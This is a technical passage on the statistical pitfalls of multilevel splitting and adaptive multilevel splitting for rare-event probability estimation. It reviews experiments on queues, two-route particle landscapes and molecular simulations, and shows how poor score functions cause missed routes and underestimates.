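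A chain mixes poorly if it takes many moves to get far from its starting point. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) reports that the original Metropolis algorithm, a standard way to build such chains, produces very highly correlated states when the inputs have many dimensions. The copies then stay close to their parents.

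Poor mixing does not bias the estimate when the levels are fixed, as L'Ecuyer, Botev and Kroese (2018) prove in *On a Generalized Splitting Method for Sampling from a Conditional Distribution*. An input that has just passed a level already has the correct distribution for that level, and every move of the chain preserves that distribution. If the chain never moves, the method reduces to plain sampling of the starting inputs, which is correct on average but nearly always returns zero. The method also requires the inputs above the last level to be exactly the failures, because it counts every input above that level as a failure.

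True bias can appear when levels are adaptive, meaning that the program chooses each level from the same inputs that it then copies. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) states that subset simulation, the engineering version of this method, has a bias of order 1/N, where N is the number of samples per level. The bias arises because the estimates of the stage probabilities are correlated. Using ten times as many samples per level reduces the bias to about a tenth, but doing ten times as many runs does not change it.

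Golikov and colleagues measured how much mixing their adaptive algorithm needs. They used two test statistics with known exact probabilities, between about 10⁻⁸⁵ and 10⁻²⁴³, and counted how often an approximate 95 per cent interval contained the true probability in 100 runs. When the chains were too short, the intervals missed the true probability too often. For one of the statistics, the algorithm needed about 0.5 accepted moves per data point in the smaller group when it refreshed every replica at each level, but about 5 when it discarded the lowest replica at each step and refreshed only the new copies. They report that small biases can grow from level to level when only the new copies are refreshed.

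Some chains cannot reach every high-scoring input. In an example from Golikov and colleagues, a two-sided test gives the highest possible score to two opposite arrangements of the data. The chain cannot get from one to the other without passing through lower scores, which it rejects. If all the replicas end up near one arrangement, longer chains will not find the other.

Even perfect mixing gives the wrong answer if the inputs come from the wrong distribution. Suppose a system fails when a measured quantity is more than six standard deviations above its mean. The failure probability is about 10⁻⁹ if the quantity has a normal distribution, but about 3 × 10⁻⁴ if it has a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The two distributions look similar near the centre, where nearly all the data lie. An analyst who fits the normal one by mistake will get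 a precise estimate that is about 300,000 times too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, attribute some severe underestimates to this kind of mismatch in the tails of a fitted distribution rather than to poor mixing.

| Cause | Do more runs help? | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Missed route (apparent bias) | Yes, but the number needed may be unaffordable | A few runs give far higher estimates than the rest, if there are enough runs to include them |
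| Failures that score below the last level | No | Record every simulated failure, including those in discarded replicas, and check its score |
| Mishandled ties | No | Check that the program discards all tied replicas together, and test it on problems with known answers |
| Skipped fixed levels | No | Look for steps that cross two levels at once, and check the number of copies |
| Incomplete restart | No | Restore the same saved state many times, and compare what follows with uninterrupted trajectories |
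| Reused random numbers | Only as much as in plain sampling | Check whether branches repeat their parents' paths |
| Poor mixing with fixed levels | Yes, but perhaps very slowly | Measure how far copies move from their parents |
| Poor mixing with adaptive levels | No, but longer chains or more replicas per run usually do | Lengthen the chains and see whether the average changes |
| Wrong input distribution | No | Compare the fitted distribution with real inputs, especially in the tails |

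## Experiments on queues and two-route systems

To test for apparent bias, experimenters need to know the failure probability from another method. They therefore use small systems, for which a computer can solve the exact equations or carry out millions of runs. Some experiments have used networks of queues. Others have used a single particle that random kicks push around an energy landscape, which is a common simplified model of a molecule changing shape. None of these experiments involved a language model.

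### Two queues in series

Glasserman and colleagues simulated a network of two queues. Customers arrive at random, wait for the first server, then wait for the second and leave. Failure means that both queues reach length k before the network is next empty. The program split a trajectory each time both queues had passed the next in a series of lengths below k, so the score was in effect the length of the shorter queue.

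They simulated two cases with the same splitting factor but different relative server speeds. Each simulation took 16 hours on an IBM workstation, covered about 12 billion transitions (single arrivals or completed services) and gave estimates for several values of k at once. The network is simple enough that they could also calculate the exact probabilities by solving sets of linear equations.

In the first case, the first server is slower than the second, so the second queue is usually short. It grows long only if the first server works unusually fast for a long time, and the first queue must already hold many customers to keep that server busy. Both queues therefore become long in two stages. The first queue grows well beyond k on its own, then drains into the second until both hold about k customers.

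An example shows why the score does not follow this build-up. Suppose one customer arrives per minute, the first server can serve two per minute and the second three, and k is 20. The usual way to find the typical path to failure in such a network is to run it backwards in time from the moment of failure. In this reversed network, customers enter the second queue at one per minute, move to the first queue at three per minute, and leave the first queue at two per minute. Starting from 20 customers in each queue, the second shrinks by two per minute and is empty after ten minutes, while the first grows by one per minute and reaches 30. In forward time, the first queue therefore grows to about 30 while the second stays short, and then over the next ten minutes the second rises to 20 as the first falls to 20.

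On this path, the first queue holds 25 customers when the second reaches 10. But most trajectories have only about 10 customers in the first queue when both queues have reached 10. With these rates, each extra customer in the first queue halves the long-run probability, so 25 customers are about 33,000 times less likely than 10. Very roughly, one in 33,000 entries to the level at 10 is on the main path to failure, so nearly all the copies start away from that path.

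If the two servers change places, so that the first serves three customers per minute and the second two, both queues shrink by one per minute in the backward calculation. In forward time they grow together, and the length of the shorter queue is a good guide to how far the build-up has gone. Glasserman and colleagues simulated this situation in their second case.

In the first case, the estimates fell further below the exact values as k increased, and one was five orders of magnitude too low. The estimates in the second case were much better, but their relative error also grew with k, and at least one 99 per cent confidence interval was far from the exact value. Glasserman and colleagues had predicted some trouble here, because their calculations show that trajectories can also enter the halfway level at points that are hard to reach but from which failure is much more likely than usual.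 These rare entries inflate the variance even though they lie off the main path.

A programming error is an unlikely explanation. The same code, apart from the part that generates the transitions, had earlier achieved relative errors below 20 per cent in less than ten minutes on the same workstation, for models in which failure becomes rare along essentially one dimension. However, each case used only one long simulation, so the experiment shows how wrong an estimate can be but not how much estimates vary from run to run.

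### A better score for queues in series

The obvious remedy is a score that also counts the customers waiting in the first queue. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese tested such a score on two queues in series in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*. They defined failure differently, as an overflow of the second queue alone, and gave the first queue a limited capacity. Earlier work by Anantharam and others had shown that when the first server is the bottleneck, the first queue typically builds up on its own and then empties into the second until the second overflows. A score based on the length of the second queue does not change while the first queue is building up.

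The committor can be calculated for this small network. Garvels and colleagues based one score on it and compared this with using the length of the second queue as the score. In the following table, the percentages are the relative errors estimated from each simulation's own output. The last column, calculated from their results, is the factor by which the committor-based score shortens the computing time for a given precision.

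| Service rate of first server | Overflow length | Estimate with committor-based score | Estimate with length of second queue | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.01 × 10⁻²⁶ (3%) | 1.17 × 10⁻²⁶ (20%) | 470 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.40 × 10⁻³⁹ (3%) | 1.42 × 10⁻³⁹ (15%) | 230 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.12 × 10⁻⁵² (6%) | 2.38 × 10⁻⁵² (39%) | 690 |
| 3 | 50 | 7.15 × 10⁻²⁵ (2%) | 7.04 × 10⁻²⁵ (4%) | 120 |
| 3 | 75 | 6.95 × 10⁻³⁷ (2%) | 1.02 × 10⁻³⁶ (35%) | 9,200 |
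| 3 | 100 | 7.22 × 10⁻⁴⁹ (3%) | 5.54 × 10⁻⁴⁹ (10%) | 320 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.77 × 10⁻²⁴ (1%) | 1.79 × 10⁻²⁴ (3%) | 60 |
| 4 | 75 | 2.07 × 10⁻³⁶ (1%) | 2.01 × 10⁻³⁶ (8%) | 450 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.49 × 10⁻⁴⁸ (2%) | 2.17 × 10⁻⁴⁸ (4%) | 33 |

Garvels and colleagues put the typical gain between 2 and 200, but the values in their table imply gains of about 30 to 9,000.

The poor score caused no large underestimate. Every estimate is within 50 per cent of the other score's, probably in part because the first queue's limited capacity restricts how far it can build up unnoticed. But there are traces of apparent bias at an overflow length of 100. If the other score's estimates are taken as correct, the poor score's estimate was 23 per cent too low when the first server's rate was 3 and 13 per cent too low when it was 4. Both gaps are about three standard errors. These two simulations also had smaller reported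 errors than the corresponding ones at length 75, although overflow at 100 is about a trillion times rarer. They probably happened to contain none of the rare high values, which lowered both the estimate and its reported error. The estimate that was 47 per cent too high had a reported error of 35 per cent.

For three queues in series, the committor was too hard to calculate, so Garvels and colleagues estimated it by simulating the network backwards in time. They could do this because the long-run behaviour of the networks they studied is known. The resulting score was about 8 times as efficient as a score based on the length of the last queue when overflow meant 10 customers, about 80 times at 15 and about 370 times at 20. They regard the queue-length score's result at 20 as unreliable, so the last figure is only a rough guide.

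### A particle with two routes

The queueing experiments have one main path, and a poor score misses its early part. Bréhier and colleagues used a system with two routes and recorded which one each run found. A particle moves across a landscape with deep wells at (−1, 0) on the left and (1, 0) on the right. It starts at (−0.9, 0), near the bottom of the left well, and nearly always falls back in. Failure means reaching the right well before falling back into the left one.

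A hill separates the wells, and the particle can go around it by two routes. On a map of the landscape, the lower route runs almost straight across, over a pass near (0, −0.3). The upper route crosses a pass near (−0.6, 1.1) into a third, shallow well, then a small ridge into the right well. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) gives the heights for essentially the same landscape. The pass on the lower route is about 2.6 units of energy above the left well, and the pass on the upper route is about 2.32 above it. The small ridge is only about 0.52 above the floor of the shallow well.

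The chance of climbing to a height h falls roughly as e^(−βh), where β is the inverse temperature. A higher β means weaker random kicks. The upper route is longer, but its pass is lower, so it becomes the main route when the kicks are weak. At β = 10, the highest value for which Bréhier and colleagues report full results, about three-quarters of the failures take the upper route.

The three scores compared were the distance from the left well, the closeness to the right well (2 minus the distance to it), and the horizontal position. All three look reasonable. The positions of the passes show how differently the scores rate the two routes.

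| Score | At the start | At the pass on the upper route | At the pass on the lower route | Last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from left well | 0.10 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| Closeness to right well | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| Horizontal position | −0.90 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the score is the distance from the left well, a trajectory has a similar score at the main pass on either route. If the score is closeness to the right well, a trajectory that has climbed the pass on the upper route scores lower than it did at the start. If the score is the horizontal position, that trajectory's score has risen by only 0.3.

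Where the horizontal position is −0.6, a particle on the direct path is at a height of only about 1, according to the formula for the landscape, whereas one on the upper route has to climb to 2.32. At β = 10, this difference makes a particle a few hundred thousand times less likely to be at the upper pass than at the same horizontal position on the direct path. Yet a particle that has crossed the upper pass into the shallow well has about an even chance of reaching the right well, while one on the direct path still has most of the climb ahead. By the time the levels have passed −0.6, a run with 100 replicas will usually have copied only trajectories on the direct path.

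Bréhier and colleagues ran AMS up to six million times for each score, using 100 replicas and replacing one at a time. They classed each failure as upper or lower by where the trajectory first crossed the middle of the map. The following results are for β = 10.

| | Distance from left well | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a non-zero estimate | 62% | 92% |
| Of these, runs with failures by the upper route only | 51% | 0.04% |
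| Of these, runs with failures by both routes | 1% | 1% |
| Of these, runs with failures by the lower route only | 48% | 99% |
| Average estimate from upper-only runs | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Average estimate from lower-only runs | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average estimate from all runs | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Probability of failure by the upper route, with 95% interval | (4.6 ± 0.09) × 10⁻¹¹ | (5.0 ± 3.5) × 10⁻¹¹ |
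| Probability of failure by the lower route, with 95% interval | (1.6 ± 0.15) × 10⁻¹¹ | (1.8 ± 0.11) × 10⁻¹¹ |

The two scores agree on the probability of each route, as the theorem on unbiasedness requires. With the distance score, about half the successful runs find the upper route, and their estimates are of the same order of magnitude as the others. With the horizontal position, just one successful run in 2,500 finds only the upper route, and its estimate is on average about 8,000 times as high as that of a run that finds only the lower route. Both scores measure the lower route about equally well. A modest number of runs with the horizontal position therefore in effect estimates only the lower route's probability, which is about a quarter of the total.

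In this experiment, the share of runs that give a non-zero estimate is a misleading sign of which score is better. The distance score is better, but only 62 per cent of its runs gave a non-zero estimate, against 92 per cent with the horizontal position. Bréhier and colleagues attribute this to the shallow well just short of the distance score's last level. Replicas get trapped there, and new branches tend to fall back without going any further than their parents.

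If every failure in a run takes the same route, that is also weak evidence, because the failures may only share an ancestor. The final replicas of a run tend to descend from very few of the original ones. In one run with 20 replicas, at a higher temperature, all 20 came from two ancestors. With either score, only about 1 per cent of successful runs contained failures by both routes.

The averages also depend heavily on a small number of runs. Bréhier and colleagues ranked the six million estimates for each score and recalculated the average without the highest ones.

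| Score (β = 10) | Average of all runs | Without the highest 100 | Without the highest 1,000 | Share of the average due to the highest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from left well | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 11% |
| Closeness to right well | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | 92% |
| Horizontal position | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 77% |

(For the horizontal position, the paper gives an overall average of 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ in this comparison and 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ in the breakdown by route. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty.)

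When the score was horizontal position, one run in every 60,000 supplied three-quarters of the average. About 2,200 of the six million runs found only the upper route, so even most of those probably contributed little. When the score was closeness to the right well, the average after six million runs was still about twice the value from the distance score, because a few very high estimates had pushed it above the true probability.

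Bréhier and colleagues also tracked the average estimate and its 95 per cent confidence interval as the runs accumulated. For small numbers of runs, the intervals for the different scores were narrow and did not overlap, which would normally mean at least one of the programs was wrong. The intervals were too narrow because the very high estimates had not yet occurred. When one did, the average rose and the interval widened suddenly.

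A high estimate makes the average jump more if it comes in an earlier run. The 100 highest estimates for the horizontal position average 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the first estimate of this size comes in the 100,000th run, it adds 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to the average, tripling it from about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The interval then extends about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ on either side, so it reaches below zero. If the same estimate comes in the 10,000th run, it raises the average to about five times the true probability.

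With enough runs, the three intervals overlapped at β = 8.67, 9.33 and 10. Rarer failures required more runs, and at β = 13, six million were not enough.

Missed routes do not account for all of the scatter, since even the estimates for the lower route alone had a standard deviation many times their mean. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of a single run at β = 10 was about 35 times the true probability for the distance score, the best of the three, and about 700 times for the horizontal position. With an ideal score and 100 replicas, it would be about half the true probability. Real runs that miss a route may therefore agree with one another much less closely than those in the earlier worked example, although their average is still too low.

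### The same landscape with one route or two

The two-route landscape leaves open whether the second route causes the large fluctuations, or whether any failure with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ would do so. Bréhier and colleagues therefore used a second landscape in which a single parameter, γ, changes the number of routes. Its energy is

E(x, y) = γ(x − y)² + ½[V(x) + V(y)], with V(z) = z⁴/4 − z²/2

The coordinates x and y are like two linked switches, each most stable at −1 or +1. The parameter γ sets the strength of the link. Both switches start close to −1, and failure means both reach +1 before returning.

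When the link is strong (γ above 1/8), the two switches have to move together, and the only pass is at (0, 0). When the link is weaker, one switch can lead, and there are two passes. At γ = 0.1, the formula gives passes at about (0.45, −0.45), where x leads, and (−0.45, 0.45), where y leads. The two routes are mirror images, so each accounts for half of the failures.

Bréhier and colleagues compared four scores: the distance from the starting well, the closeness to the other well, the average of x and y, and x alone. The first three treat both switches alike, but the fourth ignores the second switch. On the route where y leads, x has reached only −0.45 at the top of the pass. On the route where x leads, x passes −0.45 before the system has climbed half as high, so levels based on x strongly favour that route.

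With one route (γ = 1), all four scores gave overlapping confidence intervals and similar fluctuations at every temperature Bréhier and colleagues tried, including β = 80, where the failure was too rare for plain sampling. At β = 10, 20 and 40, the results also matched those from 600 million plain trajectories, which gave probabilities of 2.8 × 10⁻², 2.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. With two routes (γ = 0.1) at β = 80, the three symmetric scores still worked well, but the estimates based on x alone fluctuated much more. They saw this with 10, 100 and 1,000 replicas per run.

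The failure probability was about the same with one route as with two. The height of the pass hardly changes either: it is 0.25 above the starting well at γ = 1 and 0.24 at γ = 0.1. A score based on x alone was adequate in one case and poor in the other, so the rarity of the failure cannot explain the difference. The second route matters because the score changes differently along it than along the first. Rolland and Simonnet's results support this explanation. They used horizontal position as the score on another landscape with two mirror-image routes, where it rises in the same way along both, and found very little skew.

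The experiment is less informative about the size of the error. The two routes are equally likely, so an estimate that misses one completely is too low by only a factor of two.

### More replicas in each run

Bréhier and colleagues used at most 1,000 replicas. Rolland and Simonnet tested whether using more replicas solves the problem, with up to 50,000 per run on the landscape with an upper and a lower route. They compared three scores: the horizontal position, a distance from the left well that gives less weight to vertical movement, and the committor, which they obtained by solving its equation on a grid. They did at least 2,000 runs for most settings, but only several hundred for the largest.

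They measured the number of iterations each run needed. Runs that stop early give high estimates, so a negative skew in this number means that a few runs give estimates far above the rest. The values below are for 100 replicas at β = 5, where the main route changes from the lower to the upper. The first column gives the scatter on a scale whose ideal value, according to Rolland and Simonnet, is 1.

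| Score | Scatter | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Committor | 1.6 | +0.05 |
| Horizontal position | 3.9 | −1.70 |
| Weighted distance from left well | 10.7 | +2.30 |

The ranking of scores in small runs can be misleading. At this size, the weighted distance looks like the worst of the three, but its skew was much smaller with about 250 replicas or more. The skew for the horizontal position did not depend on the number of replicas in the range tested.

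The most important result is that the variance can be close to its ideal value when the estimates are badly wrong. With the horizontal position as the score, the variance was much larger than the ideal value near β = 5, where the route changes. As β increased further and failure became rarer, the variance fell back towards the ideal value, which is usually a sign that the method is working well. But the estimates got worse over the same range, and were eventually too low by more than a factor of ten. The variance had become small because almost every run missed the upper route.

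The size of the error fits this explanation. If a run finds only the lower route, its estimate falls roughly as e^(−2.6β), while the true probability falls as e^(−2.32β). The logarithm of the error should therefore grow by 0.28 per unit of β, and Rolland and Simonnet measured about 0.25. With the committor as the score, the variance stayed close to its ideal value throughout.

Rolland and Simonnet describe the error as a bias that remains as the number of replicas tends to infinity. They averaged the number of iterations per replica, which corresponds to the logarithm of the estimate, so their finding is consistent with the proof that the estimates themselves are correct on average. Rare high estimates barely affect an average of logarithms. In the results of Bréhier and colleagues, one run in 2,500 gave an estimate about 8,000 times as high as usual. Such runs account for most of the ordinary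 average, but they raise the average logarithm by less than 0.004. Analysts may be tempted to average the logarithms when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, but the result is then truly biased.

Their program starts a new branch at the first state at or above the current level, although AMS requires a state strictly above it. This difference is unlikely to be the cause, because they obtained the same results with time steps ten times longer and ten times shorter.

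More replicas helped, but slowly. Trajectories by the upper route take much longer because the particle gets trapped in the shallow well, so the average duration of a run's trajectories shows whether it has found that route. With the horizontal position as the score, the average duration was correct up to a certain β and then fell back to the value for the lower route. Larger runs stayed correct up to higher values of β, but every run, however large, returned to the lower route beyond some β.

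Rolland and Simonnet conclude that the number of replicas must grow exponentially with β to keep the durations accurate. The failure probability p falls exponentially with β, so the required number grows like some power of 1/p. Under an ideal score it would grow only like the logarithm of 1/p. They support the conclusion with a three-state model, with one state for each well, that reproduces the rise and fall in the average duration. The model is weaker evidence than the simulations because it represents a limited number of replicas by cutting off all trajectories above a certain duration, and the link between that cut-off and the number of replicas is an assumption.

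## How often a route is missed at realistic numbers of runs

A set of independent runs misses a route only if every run in the set misses it. If a single run finds the route with probability q, the probability that N runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ᴺ

If each run has probability q of finding the route, the chance that all N runs miss it falls to 5 per cent when N is about 3/q. Suppose one run in 100 finds the route. Ten runs then all miss it 90 per cent of the time, 100 runs all miss it 37 per cent of the time, and an analyst needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. The analyst does not know q, which can be far smaller than the route's share of the failures.

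### Finding the second route once

Bréhier and colleagues published results for the particle with two routes, from which q can be calculated. With horizontal position as the score and β = 10, 92 per cent of runs gave a non-zero estimate, and 0.04 per cent of those contained failures by the upper route only. So q is about 0.92 × 0.0004, or 0.00037, although about three-quarters of all failures take the upper route. The same calculation gives the following values for the other temperatures, and for distance from the left well as the score.

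| | β = 8.67 | β = 9.33 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability p | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| q with horizontal position | 0.00079 | 0.00049 | 0.00037 |
| Chance that 100 runs all miss | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Chance that 1,000 runs all miss | 45% | 62% | 69% |
| Runs for a 95% chance of one sighting | 3,800 | 6,200 | 8,100 |
| q with distance from left well | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
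| Runs for a 95% chance of one sighting | 7 | 7 | 8 |

At β = 10, eight runs with the distance score are enough to see the upper route. An analyst who uses the horizontal position as the score needs about a thousand times as many runs for the same particle and number of replicas.

These values of q count only runs in which every failure took the upper route. About 1 per cent of the successful runs contained failures by both routes, so the chance that 100 runs show no upper-route failure is lower, about 38 per cent. (Bréhier and colleagues give the share of mixed runs only to the nearest per cent, so the true figure could be from 24 to 61 per cent.) But the mixed runs hardly affect the estimate. With the horizontal position as the score at β = 10, their average estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, slightly less than that of the runs that found only the lower route. In more than half of all sets of 100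 runs, an analyst who recorded the routes would therefore see the upper one at least once and still get an average that is far too low.

### One sighting is not enough

Even a run that finds only the upper route usually adds little to the average. With the horizontal position as the score at β = 10, most of the average came from the 100 highest of the six million estimates. The next 900 were about 100 times lower on average than the top 100, judging from the averages with and without them.

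The analyst therefore needs about 180,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of getting an estimate as high as the top 100. The table below compares this with the easier targets.

| Number of runs | Chance of no upper-only run | Chance of no estimate as high as the top 1,000 | Chance of no estimate as high as the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 85% | 98% |
| 8,100 | 5% | 26% | 87% |
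| 18,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 180,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5% |

Of all sets of 1,000 runs, 85 per cent contain none of the 1,000 highest estimates. The expected average of such a set is 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹, about a sixth of the true probability. If a set contains some of the 1,000 highest estimates but none of the 100 highest, its average is usually still too low. With the distance score, a set of 1,000 runs that contains none of that score's 1,000 highest estimates has an expected average of 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹, only 23 per cent too low.

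A single very high estimate does not make the average accurate either. The analyst can expect three such estimates in 180,000 runs, but may get one or six by chance. With horizontal position as the score, the standard deviation of one run's estimate is about 700 times p, so the average of 180,000 runs has a relative error of about 165 per cent. Reducing the relative error to 10 per cent takes roughly 50 million runs, compared with about 120,000 for the distance score.

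The results at β = 13 also suggest that finding a route in some runs is not enough to make the three scores' estimates agree. If q keeps falling at the rate in the first table, it will be about 0.00007 at β = 13, and about 400 of six million runs will find only the upper route. Yet the confidence intervals of the three scores still did not overlap after six million runs. This extrapolation is rough because it uses only three rounded values.

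Bréhier and colleagues warn that nobody can tell in advance whether a given number of runs is large enough. The calculations above were possible only because they had already done six million runs.

### What the runs cost

Lopes and Lelièvre (2017), in *Analysis of the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting method*, note that results for the ideal score are a useful guide for other scores. With 100 replicas and a p of 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, the ideal number of iterations, n × ln(1/p), is about 2,350, and each iteration simulates one partial trajectory. A typical run with the horizontal position as the score gives a lower estimate, so it needs a few more iterations, or about 2,400. The 100 whole trajectories at the start add about 4 per cent to the number of trajectories simulated.

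| Method and goal at β = 10 | Runs | Trajectories, whole or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position, 95% chance of one upper-only run | 8,100 | 20 million |
| Horizontal position, 95% chance of one estimate as high as the top 100 | 180,000 | 430 million |
| Horizontal position, 10% relative error | 50 million | 120 billion |
| Distance from left well, 10% relative error | 120,000 | 290 million |
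| Plain sampling, 95% chance of one failure by the upper route | – | 65 billion |
| Plain sampling, 10% relative error | – | 1.6 trillion |

Even with a poor score, splitting needs about 3,000 times fewer trajectories than plain sampling to find the upper route once, and about 13 times fewer to reach a 10 per cent error. But in the earlier worked example, plain sampling was more likely to find the hidden route for the same computation. The results probably differ because trajectories in that example had to enter the hidden route before any copying took place, whereas here the horizontal position rises a little on the way up to the upper pass, so some of the early copying helps there too.

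The number of trajectories is only an approximate measure of computing time, because a plain trajectory usually ends quickly, while a branch that starts partway up the hill may take longer, especially if it gets trapped in the shallow well. If the average branch takes ten times as long as a plain trajectory, the horizontal position loses most of its advantage at 10 per cent error, but the distance score still needs hundreds of times less computing time than plain sampling.

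Simulating millions of trajectories is practical for a particle on a two-dimensional map, but not for most molecules or for an AI agent that makes many model calls per trajectory. Lopes and Lelièvre report that, for one starting state of a small molecule, where the probability being estimated was 10⁻⁷, 1,000 runs took just under two days on 32 processor cores, while direct simulation took more than a week. At that speed, 8,100 runs would take about 16 days and 180,000 runs about a year.

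### Runs and replicas in published applications

By 2018, according to Bréhier and Lelièvre, researchers had applied AMS to molecular dynamics, turbulence, nuclear physics and Bose–Einstein condensates, among other subjects. The molecular studies show how many runs are practical in an application.

Lopes and Lelièvre compared two scores on alanine dipeptide, a small, standard test molecule with two stable arrangements. It changes from one to the other after about 300 nanoseconds on average, which is fast enough to check the results by direct simulation. One score depends on a single angle of the molecule, and the other on the distances from the two arrangements in a map of two angles. Lopes and Lelièvre did about 200 runs per score from each of four starting states, and both scores gave probabilities that agreed with direct simulation. The distance-based score tended to give narrower confidence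 intervals, even though it is constant over a large region and so produces many ties.

Lopes and Lelièvre conclude that AMS is robust to the choice of score, and their data support this for two sensible scores. But the score based on one angle already allows for different routes, because they designed it to rise whichever way the angle turns towards its target value. They did not test a score that rises from one side only, which could have hidden routes that turn the other way. The agreement with direct simulation is stronger evidence that these runs missed no important route, because direct simulation does not depend on a score.

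Later in the study, to calculate the average transition time, Lopes and Lelièvre at first used the same 500 starting states in all 1,000 runs, so the runs were not independent. Results from the two scores agreed with each other, but for some definitions of the starting surface both differed from direct simulation. The chance of a transition depended strongly on the starting state, and 500 states were too few to represent the full range. When they drew new starting states for every run, the probabilities agreed with direct simulation.

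The formula (1 − q)ᴺ does not apply to runs that share their starting states. Suppose only one starting state in 1,000 leads to the main route. If 1,000 runs share a fixed set of 500 starting states, there is a 61 per cent chance that the set contains no such state, in which case every run misses the route. If each run draws 500 new states instead, the runs use 500,000 in total, of which about 500 lead to the main route.

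**Reactions on catalysts and in gases.** *Unbiased molecular dynamics for the direct determination of catalytic reaction times* (Pigeon, Corral Valero and Raybaud, 2025) estimated reaction rates from 10 to 40 runs of 200 to 800 replicas. The rate is how often the molecule leaves its starting arrangement, multiplied by the probability that it then reaches the new one before returning. If the runs miss a route, the estimates of the probability and the rate are too low by the same factor.

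The first reaction studied forms a water molecule on the surface of alumina. The score is the same throughout, and only the numbers of runs and replicas vary in the results below.

| Replicas per run | Runs | Rate (10¹⁰ per second) | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 8.9 | 50% |
| 200 | 20 | 9.2 | 46% |
| 200 | 30 | 9.6 | 38% |
| 200 | 40 | 10.6 | 29% |
| 400 | 10 | 12.3 | 45% |
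| 400 | 20 | 14.2 | 29% |
| 800 | 10 | 14.3 | 18% |

The estimated rate rises with the number of runs and with the number of replicas, as expected if small samples usually lack the rare high estimates. However, the intervals overlap, so the rise may be due to chance. The scatter between runs is easier to interpret. With ten runs of 200 replicas, a half-width of 50 per cent implies that single runs scatter by about 80 per cent. If the score were the committor, runs of this size would scatter so much only for probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and this reaction is far more likely than that. So either the score is far from the committor, or the chance of reacting differs greatly between starting states.

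The second reaction starts from protonated isobutanol in a gas and has several possible products. Pigeon and colleagues built the score from trajectories on one reaction path, then checked that it also rose along the other path, which leads to the tertiary carbocation. All the results are for 800 replicas. After ten runs, the estimated rate for this product was 1.7 × 10⁹ per second, with a 95 per cent interval of almost ±100 per cent. After 40 runs, it was 3.9 × 10⁹ per second, with an interval of ±52 per cent, compared with about ±30 per cent for the other two products. The runs found both paths, as Pigeon and colleagues had predicted from their check, but the estimate was least precise for the path they had not used to build the score.

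**A drug-like molecule leaving a protein.** Teo, Mayne and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply AMS to a simulation of a small molecule leaving a protein. The molecule was benzamidine, which blocks the digestive enzyme trypsin. According to the review *Enhanced-Sampling Simulations for the Estimation of Ligand Binding Kinetics*, their score was the distance between the benzamidine and the amino acids around the binding site. They estimated that benzamidine leaves at a rate of 260 ± 240 per second, and they describe this as a good match with experiment. Another review, *Thermodynamics and Kinetics of Drug-Target Binding by Molecular Simulation*, gives the experimental rate as 600 ± 300 per second.

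The two ranges overlap, but the estimate has an error of more than 90 per cent, so it is compatible with many explanations. It is less than half the measured value, which could be because the runs missed a route with half of the exits. It could equally be low by chance, or because the simulated forces between atoms are slightly wrong. A narrow error range would not show which explanation is right, since a different method, metadynamics, gave 9.1 ± 2.5 per second for the same pair of molecules.

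The next table applies the formula to these run counts. Its last column gives the smallest q for which the runs had a 95 per cent chance of finding the route at least once.

| Study | Runs | Replicas per run | Scores compared | Smallest q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon and colleagues, smallest sets | 10 | 200–800 | 1 | 26% |
| Pigeon and colleagues, largest sets | 40 | 200 or 800 | 1 | 7% |
| Lopes and Lelièvre, single starting states | about 200 | – | 2 | 1.5% |
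| Lopes and Lelièvre, new starting states for each run | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Bréhier and colleagues, two-route particle at β = 10 | 6 million | 100 | 3 | 0.00005% |

For the particle with horizontal position as the score, q was 0.037 per cent. None of the molecular studies did enough runs to be likely to find a route that hard to find, although nothing indicates that their scores made any route so. A run with more replicas is more likely to find a route, so this comparison somewhat understates the chances of the studies with larger runs. But if a run with 800 replicas is as good as eight runs with 100, forty of the larger runs would still all miss the particle's upper route 89 per cent of the time.

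Some descriptions of the method may make a small number of runs seem safer than it is. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting in Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2015) recommends AMS in its abstract because it is valid for any score in the limit of many replicas. Pigeon and colleagues write that a poor score increases the variance and the computation needed but does not bias the result. Both statements are correct, but an analyst with 40 runs is far from any limit and may see no sign of the extra variance.

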